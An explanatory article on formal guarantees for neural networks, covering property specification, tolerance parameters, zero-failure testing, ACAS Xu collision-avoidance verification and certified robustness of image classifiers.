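# Formal guarantees for neural networks: how properties are stated and how tolerances are set

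## What a guarantee about a neural network says

A formal guarantee about a neural network is a precise statement about the network's behavior on a whole set of inputs, most of them untested, supported by a mathematical proof or a statistical argument. Engineers look for such guarantees where a wrong output can injure someone or damage something expensive, as in aircraft collision avoidance, medical screening and power grids. Engineers have used formal verification on conventional software for decades. Work on extending it to neural networks sped up in the 2010s, after researchers found that even very accurate networks could change their answers in response to input changes too small to see.

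A guarantee about a neural network has to specify a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs, and how much error it allows. Mathematics can settle whether the statement is true, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

### The network as a function

Once training ends, a network is a fixed function f: numbers go in, numbers come out. The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds constants (biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two outputs and every bias at zero:

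z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1, then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, and so the outputs 4 and −9. If the network is a classifier, it picks the class with the larger output, which here is class 1. Networks used in practice have the same structure but millions or billions of weights, which a training algorithm has adjusted until the outputs mostly match a large set of labeled examples.

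Class 1 also wins on a few more test inputs, but testing cannot prove that class 2 never wins, because there are infinitely many possible input pairs. We can prove it from the weights. ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least zero. With these weights, y₁ is therefore at least zero and y₂ is at most zero, so class 2 can tie but never win, whatever the input.

Developers usually report a network's accuracy on a test set rather than a guarantee. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that good behavior on finitely many inputs guarantees nothing about the rest, which may include inputs that occur often in use. A network can fail on an input very close to a tested one. For example, Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes the network's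 classification of a traffic light from red to green.

Accuracy is unreliable even as an average, because it depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures would correctly measure 94% accuracy, while a tester with the proportions reversed would correctly measure 86%. With cats and dogs in the ratio found in Germany, about four to three, the figure is 90.7%.

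### The general form of a property

Nearly every property in this field fits one template:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

X is the set of allowed inputs (the precondition) and Y is the set of acceptable outputs (the postcondition). A verifier is a program that tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample, which is an x in X whose output falls outside Y. Four kinds of property are common, and the small network can illustrate most of them.

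- **Local robustness.** For every x within distance ε of a given input x̂, f(x) is within δ of f(x̂). Take x̂ = (1, 0), let each input move by up to ε = 0.1, and watch y₁. In that region y₁ equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, which ranges from 3.4 to 4.6 around its starting value of 4. The property is true for δ = 0.6. It is false for δ = 0.5, and (1.1, −0.1) is a counterexample. For classifiers the usual version asks only that the winning class stay the same.
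- **A safety rule.** Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, cite one from an aircraft collision-avoidance network: if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". X is a block of distances, angles and speeds; Y is every output except that one.
- **Monotonicity.** If x₁ rises and x₂ stays put, y₁ never falls. This holds for the small network everywhere, since x₁ pushes z₁ and z₂ up and both push y₁ up. A lender might want the same of income and a credit score. The statement compares two runs of the network, so X is here a set of pairs of inputs.
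- **A bound on output error.** For every x in X, f(x) is within δ of g(x), where g is the exact calculation that the network replaces. If g were 4x₁, the output y₁ would be off by at most δ = 0.2 over the same small region.

The usefulness of a guarantee depends heavily on X, the set of inputs it covers. Local robustness around one photograph implies nothing about the next photograph. Global properties, which cover the whole input space or a large block of it, are more useful, but Singh and colleagues note that they are hard to write for images and text, where a single pixel or number has no clear meaning. Nobody has an exact definition of "all realistic street scenes", for example. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how people therefore approximate the realistic inputs by small regions around the examples in a data set. The guarantee then covers only those regions.

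Proving a property of a network also does not show that the network is good. Singh and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. The small network above is such a classifier (with ties going to class 1), and it passes a class-robustness check at every radius around any input labelled class 1.

A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic, which pushes ranges of numbers through the layers and takes little compute, is sound but incomplete. In the robustness example, z₁ and z₂ each range from 0.8 to 1.2. They cannot both be 1.2 at once, because that would need x₁ = 1.2, which is outside the allowed region. But the method does not track how z₁ and z₂ depend on each other, so it allows y₁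 to reach 4.8. It therefore bounds the change in y₁ by 0.8 and cannot confirm that the property holds for δ = 0.6, although it does.

Checking robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known complete verifier takes exponential time in the worst case. Singh and colleagues report that the best verifiers for large networks are sound but incomplete. An "unknown" from such a verifier is not evidence that the network violates the property.

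### Every input, most inputs, or the average

"The network is safe to within 1%" could be any of several claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The strongest guarantee follows the template as written, so the property holds for every x in X, however unlikely the input is and whether or not an attacker chose it. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that such proofs scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Participants also worried that overestimating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

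A weaker claim allows exceptions but limits their total probability, so that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution breaks the property with probability at most p\*. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines this failure probability as the sum, over all inputs that the network gets wrong, of the probability that each occurs in use. The bound holds only for the stated distribution, so the old p\* no longer applies if the network's camera moves from Arizona to Norway. It also gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not draw inputs at random and can search for a counterexample that would occur by chance only once in a billion uses.

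Testers usually can't calculate the failure probability exactly, so they estimate it from a sample, which may be unrepresentative. The guarantee then involves two probabilities. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the sample, the procedure does not certify a system whose failure probability exceeds p\*. Bensalem and colleagues rank this below both an absolute guarantee and an exactly proved probability, and they call absolute guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. Their claim of infeasibility seems right for a car in city traffic, but it is too broad for the network on its own, since verifiers do prove properties over entire regions of inputs.

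A guarantee about the average over repeated use is weaker still. The main example is conformal prediction, a method that returns a set or range of possible answers instead of a single one, wide enough to miss the truth at most a fraction p\* of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this works for any model, although a bad model produces very wide ranges. The data need only be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition.

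*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the average here is over both new inputs and the calibration data used to set the width. An unlucky calibration set can therefore leave a particular system above p\*. Ruling that out with a stated probability requires α again, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes guarantees in which the user chooses p\* and α separately.

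Averages over inputs can also "mask severe local failures" (*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications*, 2026). Suppose p\* = 0.1 and patients fall into two groups, with 90% in the first and 10% in the second. A system that is right for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second meets the limit exactly.

### Five numbers that someone has to choose

| Quantity | What it limits | Example |
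|---|---|---|
| ε, perturbation radius | the largest change to the input that the guarantee covers | each input may move by up to 0.1 |
| δ, output tolerance | the largest deviation of the output that still counts as correct | y₁ may shift by up to 0.6 |
| p\*, failure limit | the highest rate or probability of failure accepted in use | at most 1 wrong answer in 10,000 |
| α, statistical error level | the probability that the sampling procedure certifies something false | a system worse than p\* passes the test at most 5% of the time |
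| numerical tolerance | the rounding discrepancy ignored when checking a proof or counterexample | a difference of 0.0001 in a computed output |

The last of these exists because computers round numbers. Two programs running the same network can produce outputs that differ in the final digits, so a counterexample close to the boundary in one program may not be a counterexample in the other. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that allow a discrepancy of up to 0.0001 on the outputs and none on the inputs.

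Published papers use different notation. Angelopoulos and colleagues write α for the accepted miss rate, which is p\* in the table. Bensalem and colleagues write ε for the failure rate and δ for the statistical error, which are p\* and α respectively in the table. "ε = 0.01" may therefore mean a change in brightness in one paper and an accident rate in another.

The numbers also do not substitute for one another. A tiny α does not make up for a high p\*, because it only increases the certainty that the system fails at a rate no higher than p\*. A proof with ε = 0.1 rules out any failure within that radius but does not cover inputs beyond it.

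### Three things people call confidence

A classifier usually attaches a number to its answer. "Model score" is a safer name for this number than the common "confidence", because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Softmax, the standard way to compute it, raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by their sum, so the scores add up to 1. For the input (1, 0), the small network has outputs 4 and −9, and its score for class 1 is 0.999998. The network picks class 1 for every input, and this score would be the same if the correct label were class 2.

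The statistical confidence level, 1 − α, is a property of a procedure. A valid 95% procedure, repeated many times on fresh samples, gives intervals that contain the true value at least 95% of the time. It does not follow that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists that interpretation as a common fallacy, and adds that even the long-run figure depends on every assumption behind the calculation being correct. The fallacy still appears in technical work. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), which is otherwise strict, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, even studies of how well people understand these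 intervals have treated loose interpretations as correct.

A regulator would like to know something closer to assurance confidence, which is how well all the evidence supports the claim. One measure of this is the assessor's own probability, given the test results, that the failure rate is below the limit. Calculating it requires a prior, which describes the assessor's beliefs before seeing those results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with the arbitrariness of priors by requiring only a few beliefs from the assessor and then taking the lowest probability that any prior consistent with them would give. Subjective logic, a calculus for incomplete evidence, instead defines confidence as 1 minus the remaining uncertainty.

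### How long a test without failures has to be

A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, but it can still have a failure probability because its environment supplies inputs unpredictably and some of them lead to errors. Butler and Finelli made this argument for ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester wants any system with p above the limit p\* to have at most a probability α of getting through, which requires (1 − p\*)ⁿ ≤ α. Solving for n gives the length of the test:

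n = ln α / ln(1 − p\*)

For p\* = 1 in 10,000 and α = 0.05, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 clean trials. When p\* is small, n is close to 3/p\* at 95% confidence and 4.6/p\* at 99%, which matches the figures that Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain also had a target of 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the number of test demands needed for 99% confidence at between 10,000 and 100,000, and the formula gives about 46,000.

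*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions an argument that 14 clean runs may be enough for 90% reliability at 90% confidence. The formula gives 22, so the lower figure needs some further assumption.

What an assessor should believe after a system passes the test also depends on what they believed before it. An assessor might start out thinking it 10% likely that the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and 90% likely that it is 1.1 in 10,000, just over the limit. After 30,000 trials without a failure, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the system meets the limit at about 69%, even though the test's statistical confidence level is 95%.

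Testing cannot confirm that a system meets a very small limit on failure probability. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

The formula also rests on conditions that are easy to break. Trials must be independent, so 30,000 consecutive frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second, which cover less than 17 minutes of driving, count as far fewer than 30,000 trials. The failure probability must stay constant, which requires each trial to draw from the same mix of inputs, though some inputs can be harder than others. The network must also stay the same, because retraining it after a failure produces a new function and the count of trials has to restart from zero.

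The test inputs must also follow the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, and explain why similar ones are not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and the operating records contain no example of that combination. If it occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, however long it has previously run without failure.

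Finally, the calculation assumes that every failure is noticed. If the people or programs checking the outputs miss half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no observed failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

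## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a safety rule over a whole region of inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to improve on TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft have. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises its own aircraft (the ownship) to turn left, turn right or carry on. Researchers have used an early neural-network version of it as a test case for verification since 2017.

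### Why 45 networks replaced a table

The designers of ACAS X had a computer work out the avoidance rules instead of writing them by hand. They described an encounter as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes, and the computer calculated in advance which advisory best reduces the risk of collision without too many needless alerts. The resulting lookup table has a score for each advisory in each situation. For ACAS Xu, the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is too much for existing flight computers.

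Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the replacement, a set of 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance ρ between the aircraft, in feet
- the angle θ from the ownship's heading to the intruder, in radians
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, in radians
- the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

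Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Two other variables, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. There are five possible previous advisories, and the designers reduced the time to nine values, so there are 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50.

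*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulations. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for a network.

### Three rules and their numbers

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Three of them show how varied they are.

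| Property | Inputs covered | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; ownship speed ≥ 1,145; intruder speed ≤ 60 | the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; ownship speed ≥ 980; intruder speed ≥ 960 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | proved for all 42 networks tested |
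| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score | counterexample found in the one network tested |

The paper lists these bounds without deriving them and cites no aviation standard for them, although two of its five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped develop the networks. Some of the bounds can easily be traced to the training ranges, which were 0 to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) for distance, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for ownship speed, and 0 to 1,200 feet per second for intruder speed. Property 8 uses the whole distance range. Property 1 covers the fastest 5% of the ownship's speed range and the slowest 5% of the intruder's. Its distance limit, given to a thousandth of a foot, was probably a round number on a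 rescaled axis. The paper describes the score limit of 1,500 only as "a certain fixed threshold".

If two aircraft are at the same altitude, property 3 applies only once it is too late to turn. Aircraft flying at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 22 feet in that time, while a near mid-air collision is usually defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally. Proving the property therefore does not show that the system avoids any collisions, but it is still a reasonable sanity check, since a network that gave "clear of conflict" there would have learned something badly wrong.

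The region also covers only about one part in 40 million of the training range by volume. It leaves out half of the nearly head-on encounters, because headings run from −π to π and the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 excludes those just above −π.

When the verifier found an input that broke a rule, engineers also had to judge whether the network or the rule was at fault. Property 2 covers the same inputs as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the *worst* score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They treated the failure of property 8 as a fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

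### Settling a property case by case

A ReLU neuron is *on* when it passes its input through and *off* when it returns zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the allowed inputs that break the property are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. We can use linear programming to check quickly whether any solution exists. A complete verifier can therefore settle any property with linear conditions by working through the on/off patterns.

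The first two neurons of the small network in the previous section are enough to show this:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let x₁ range from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 1, and suppose we want to prove that z₁ + z₂ is never more than 2. Interval arithmetic finds that each neuron can reach 2 and bounds the sum by 4, which does not settle the question. There are four patterns to check:

| z₁ | z₂ | Condition on the inputs | z₁ + z₂ | Largest value |
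|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | −x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 0 | impossible, since x₁ would have to be 0 or less |

Every allowed input falls under at least one of the four rows, and no row exceeds 2, so the property is true. If the limit had been 1.9, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 from the first row would have been a counterexample.

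Two neurons have four patterns, and n neurons have 2ⁿ. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check. A shortcut that always works is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved NP-completeness by building logic out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With enough such pieces, a network can represent any 3-SAT problem, where the task is to assign true or false to many variables so that every clause in a long list holds. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known method does that.

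Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the on/off patterns. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables, and at first allows them to take values that don't match. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs of that neuron have failed. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, which often forces other neurons on or off. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix the rest. On property 8, Reluplex never had more than 69 splits nested inside one another.

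Most current tools use *branch and bound*. They quickly compute a bound on the output over the whole region (the next section explains how) and stop if it is tight enough to prove the property. Otherwise they split the problem in two, bound each half, and repeat on any part where the property is still unproved. They can split on a neuron, as Reluplex does, or on the inputs. In the two-neuron example, halving the range of x₂ cuts the interval bound from 4 to 3, and halving again cuts it to 2.5. Two rounds would therefore prove a limit of 2.6, but no number of rounds would prove a limit of exactly 2, because the bound approaches 2 without reaching it. Input splitting suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, but it would be impractical for a photograph with thousands of pixels if every pixel could vary.

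### From days to two minutes

In 2017 these proofs took a lot of computing time. Reluplex needed about 11 minutes per network for property 3, and about 110 hours in total for the 41 networks on which it proved property 1. Property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, took 50 hours on a single network. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers the networks' entire input range. On eight much simpler queries with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

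The size of the region affects both how long a proof takes and whether the property holds. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for a perturbation radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. Another input was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. They concluded that acceptable radii would have to be set separately for different inputs, but did not propose a way to set them.

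The 2026 verification competition used the same ten properties and 45 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organizers checked properties 1 to 4 on every network and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. They allowed 116 seconds per problem. Three of the thirteen tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since those three tools ran on graphics processors, but much of it comes from better bounds and better choices of where to split.

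At least 36 of the 47 counterexamples concern failures that Reluplex had already found in 2017, and 35 of those break property 2, whose violation had been judged acceptable. The competition also applies properties 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks handle cases in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for at least a minute, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right answer. Including these cases does no harm in a benchmark for verifiers, but it would mislead anyone who read the results as a safety assessment.

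### From a proved rule to a safe flight

All ten properties are *open-loop*, meaning they concern a single run of a network. In flight, the system runs once a second. Each advisory changes the ownship's course, which changes the next inputs, and it also helps determine which network runs next. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of runs and on how the aircraft respond to turn commands. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks prevent a collision from every possible starting position.

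A proof of that kind is *closed-loop*, and it usually relies on reachable sets. The reachable set after k seconds contains every state the two aircraft could be in by then from any allowed starting state. To compute it, a tool passes the set of starting states through the network and then through the equations of motion, and repeats this for each second. Exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so most tools enclose them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large. If the enclosure never touches the collision zone, no collision can happen. If it does touch the zone, the collision may be real or may exist only in the extra space the enclosure added.

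In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead worked backward from all near mid-air collisions, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. They divided these collisions into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remain, that set of collisions cannot happen. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

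Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks. This left only finitely many inputs to search, so the program could run the networks on each one it needed. Safety proofs by this method apply only to the rounded system. To confirm a failure, Bak and Tran replayed the path on the original networks without rounding.

The search assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that followed each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even with these favorable assumptions, it found unsafe encounters, usually in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in them too. In one, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but did not get out of the way in time. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that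 path. In a third, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the direction directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

The failures mostly involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the speeds. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner cruises, and the proof took 32 minutes. They found another failure between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

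The favorable assumptions make the failures more convincing, because pilot delay or sensor noise cannot be to blame, but they weaken the safety proof, because real aircraft have both. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

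They also checked whether simulation would have found the same problems. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, first with both aircraft at the same altitude and then with the altitude difference shrinking. At the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. With the shrinking difference, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. By the formula in the previous section, a batch with no near-collisions would support a failure rate below about 2 in a million at 95% confidence. That bound would have been correct for this mix of encounters, even though the batch had missed the unsafe ones.

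How much this matters depends on what the system is for. No advisory system can rule out every collision, since a faster intruder that deliberately pursues the ownship will hit it. The usual measure therefore compares the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without the system. A system can do very well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened otherwise, as in the encounter where the ownship turned back. Bak and Tran tested an early prototype, so their results do not show how later versions behave.

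### Closed-loop verification in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems with computer controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools were tested on 12 benchmarks, including a car that follows another car, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking maneuver.

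VerticalCAS, a benchmark related to ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending toward it at one of four speeds, and the aircraft are 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation. The rule requires the altitude difference to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. Pilots can respond to most advisories with more or less acceleration, so tools that cannot check every choice may assume either a middling response or the worst one. With the middling response, the tool CORA proved the rule for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst response, only the slowest descent passed. Each answer took less than a quarter of a second.

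At the end of the ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. A violation of the rule therefore means the altitude gap became too small while the aircraft were still far apart, and they might still correct it. A proof of the rule does not cover the moment when they pass each other, so it does not rule out a collision.

The other benchmarks show what makes closed-loop proofs hard. In the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure of the reachable set grew so quickly that CORA could neither prove nor disprove the property. Each step starts from the previous enclosure, so the extra space accumulates. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, CORA proved the property only after the range of starting states was cut to 40% of its width in each dimension, so the tool's limits, rather than the application's needs, determined which inputs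 the guarantee covers. Training can shorten verification. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

ACAS Xu can also keep some or all of its lookup table's entries instead of relying on networks alone. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a compact graph of yes/no decisions that reproduces every entry exactly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) keeps the networks but adds a small store of table entries, and the system runs a network only if the store does not cover the current input. An exact copy is guaranteed to match the table, but it also reproduces any unsafe advice the table contains, so the table still needs a closed-loop analysis.

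## Image classification: choosing how large a disturbance to withstand

The ACAS Xu properties set limits on distances, angles and speeds, which a pilot could understand and dispute. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so researchers usually verify local robustness around images whose labels they already know, which requires choosing a perturbation radius ε.

CIFAR-10 is a common benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and frog. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), it contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has three color channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255. A radius of 2/255 therefore lets each original number rise or fall by up to 2, independently of the others. Up to about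 10²¹⁴⁷ digital images lie within that radius of a single photograph, so they cannot all be tested.

The classifier has ten outputs, one per class. Its *margin* m(x) is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the other nine. Local robustness at a photograph x then means:

for every x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x, m(x′) > 0.

A verifier computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct output and each of the nine wrong ones. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts an image as certified only if all nine bounds are positive.

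### Bounding the margin

Verifiers get these bounds by *bound propagation*, which carries limits on the inputs through the network to the outputs. One neuron and two pixel values are enough to show why some ways of doing this work much better than others. Suppose the margin is

m = 0.1 + 0.5·ReLU(z) − 0.75z, where z = x₁ − x₂

and the two pixel values are equal in the original image. Then z starts at 0 and m at 0.1. If each value can move by ε, z can be anything from −2ε to 2ε.

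The margin m can be calculated exactly here. For negative z, the ReLU term is zero and m rises above 0.1. For positive z, ReLU(z) equals z, so m = 0.1 − 0.25z, which falls to 0.1 − 0.5ε at the upper end of the range. The margin therefore stays positive for every ε below 0.2.

Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. ReLU(z) is at least 0 and 0.75z is at most 1.5ε, so m is at least 0.1 − 1.5ε. This bound is positive only for ε below about 0.067, a third of the true limit. The bound is too low because it combines ReLU(z) = 0 with z = 2ε, and no input produces both.

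A better method keeps track of z by replacing the ReLU with a straight line that never lies above it. The line ReLU(z) ≥ z will do, since the two sides are equal for positive z and the left side is larger for negative z. Substituting it gives

m ≥ 0.1 + 0.5z − 0.75z = 0.1 − 0.25z ≥ 0.1 − 0.5ε,

which certifies every ε below 0.2. In fact any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, and each slope gives a valid bound:

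| Slope a | Lower bound on m | Certifies ε below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same result as interval arithmetic) | 0.1 − 1.5ε | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 − ε | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 − 0.5ε | 0.2 |

The best slope depends on the rest of the formula. If the last term had been + 0.25z, a slope of 0 would have given the exact limit, and a slope of 1 would have given a worse one.

CROWN, a widely used method, makes this kind of substitution for every neuron in a network. Where a ReLU enters with a negative weight, CROWN uses a line above the ReLU instead of below. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in the 2026 competition, adjusts the slopes step by step to raise the bound, using gradient ascent. The bounds are valid for every permitted slope, so a poor choice can make a proof fail but, rounding aside, can't lead the tool to prove a false property. With many neurons, even the best lines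 usually leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum, and the tool then splits neurons into their on and off cases, as in the collision-avoidance proofs.

### Training a network that a verifier can certify

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at the chosen ε. It can't exceed standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is often close to zero for networks trained in the ordinary way, so researchers change the training to raise it.

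*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains the two main approaches. Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. Adversarial training searches near each training image for a disturbed version with a high loss, and trains on that. The search may miss the worst version, so it gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified training* instead reduces an upper bound, calculated with interval arithmetic. Networks from adversarial training tend to be more accurate but harder to verify than those from certified training. The best recent methods combine the two.

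Training with tighter bounds than those from interval arithmetic tends to produce worse networks. One explanation that Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimize. Loose bounds during training don't weaken the guarantee, because a stronger verifier checks the finished network separately.

Ladner and colleagues report that the proposer of one benchmark in the 2026 competition trained its networks with state-of-the-art methods, then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

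| ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

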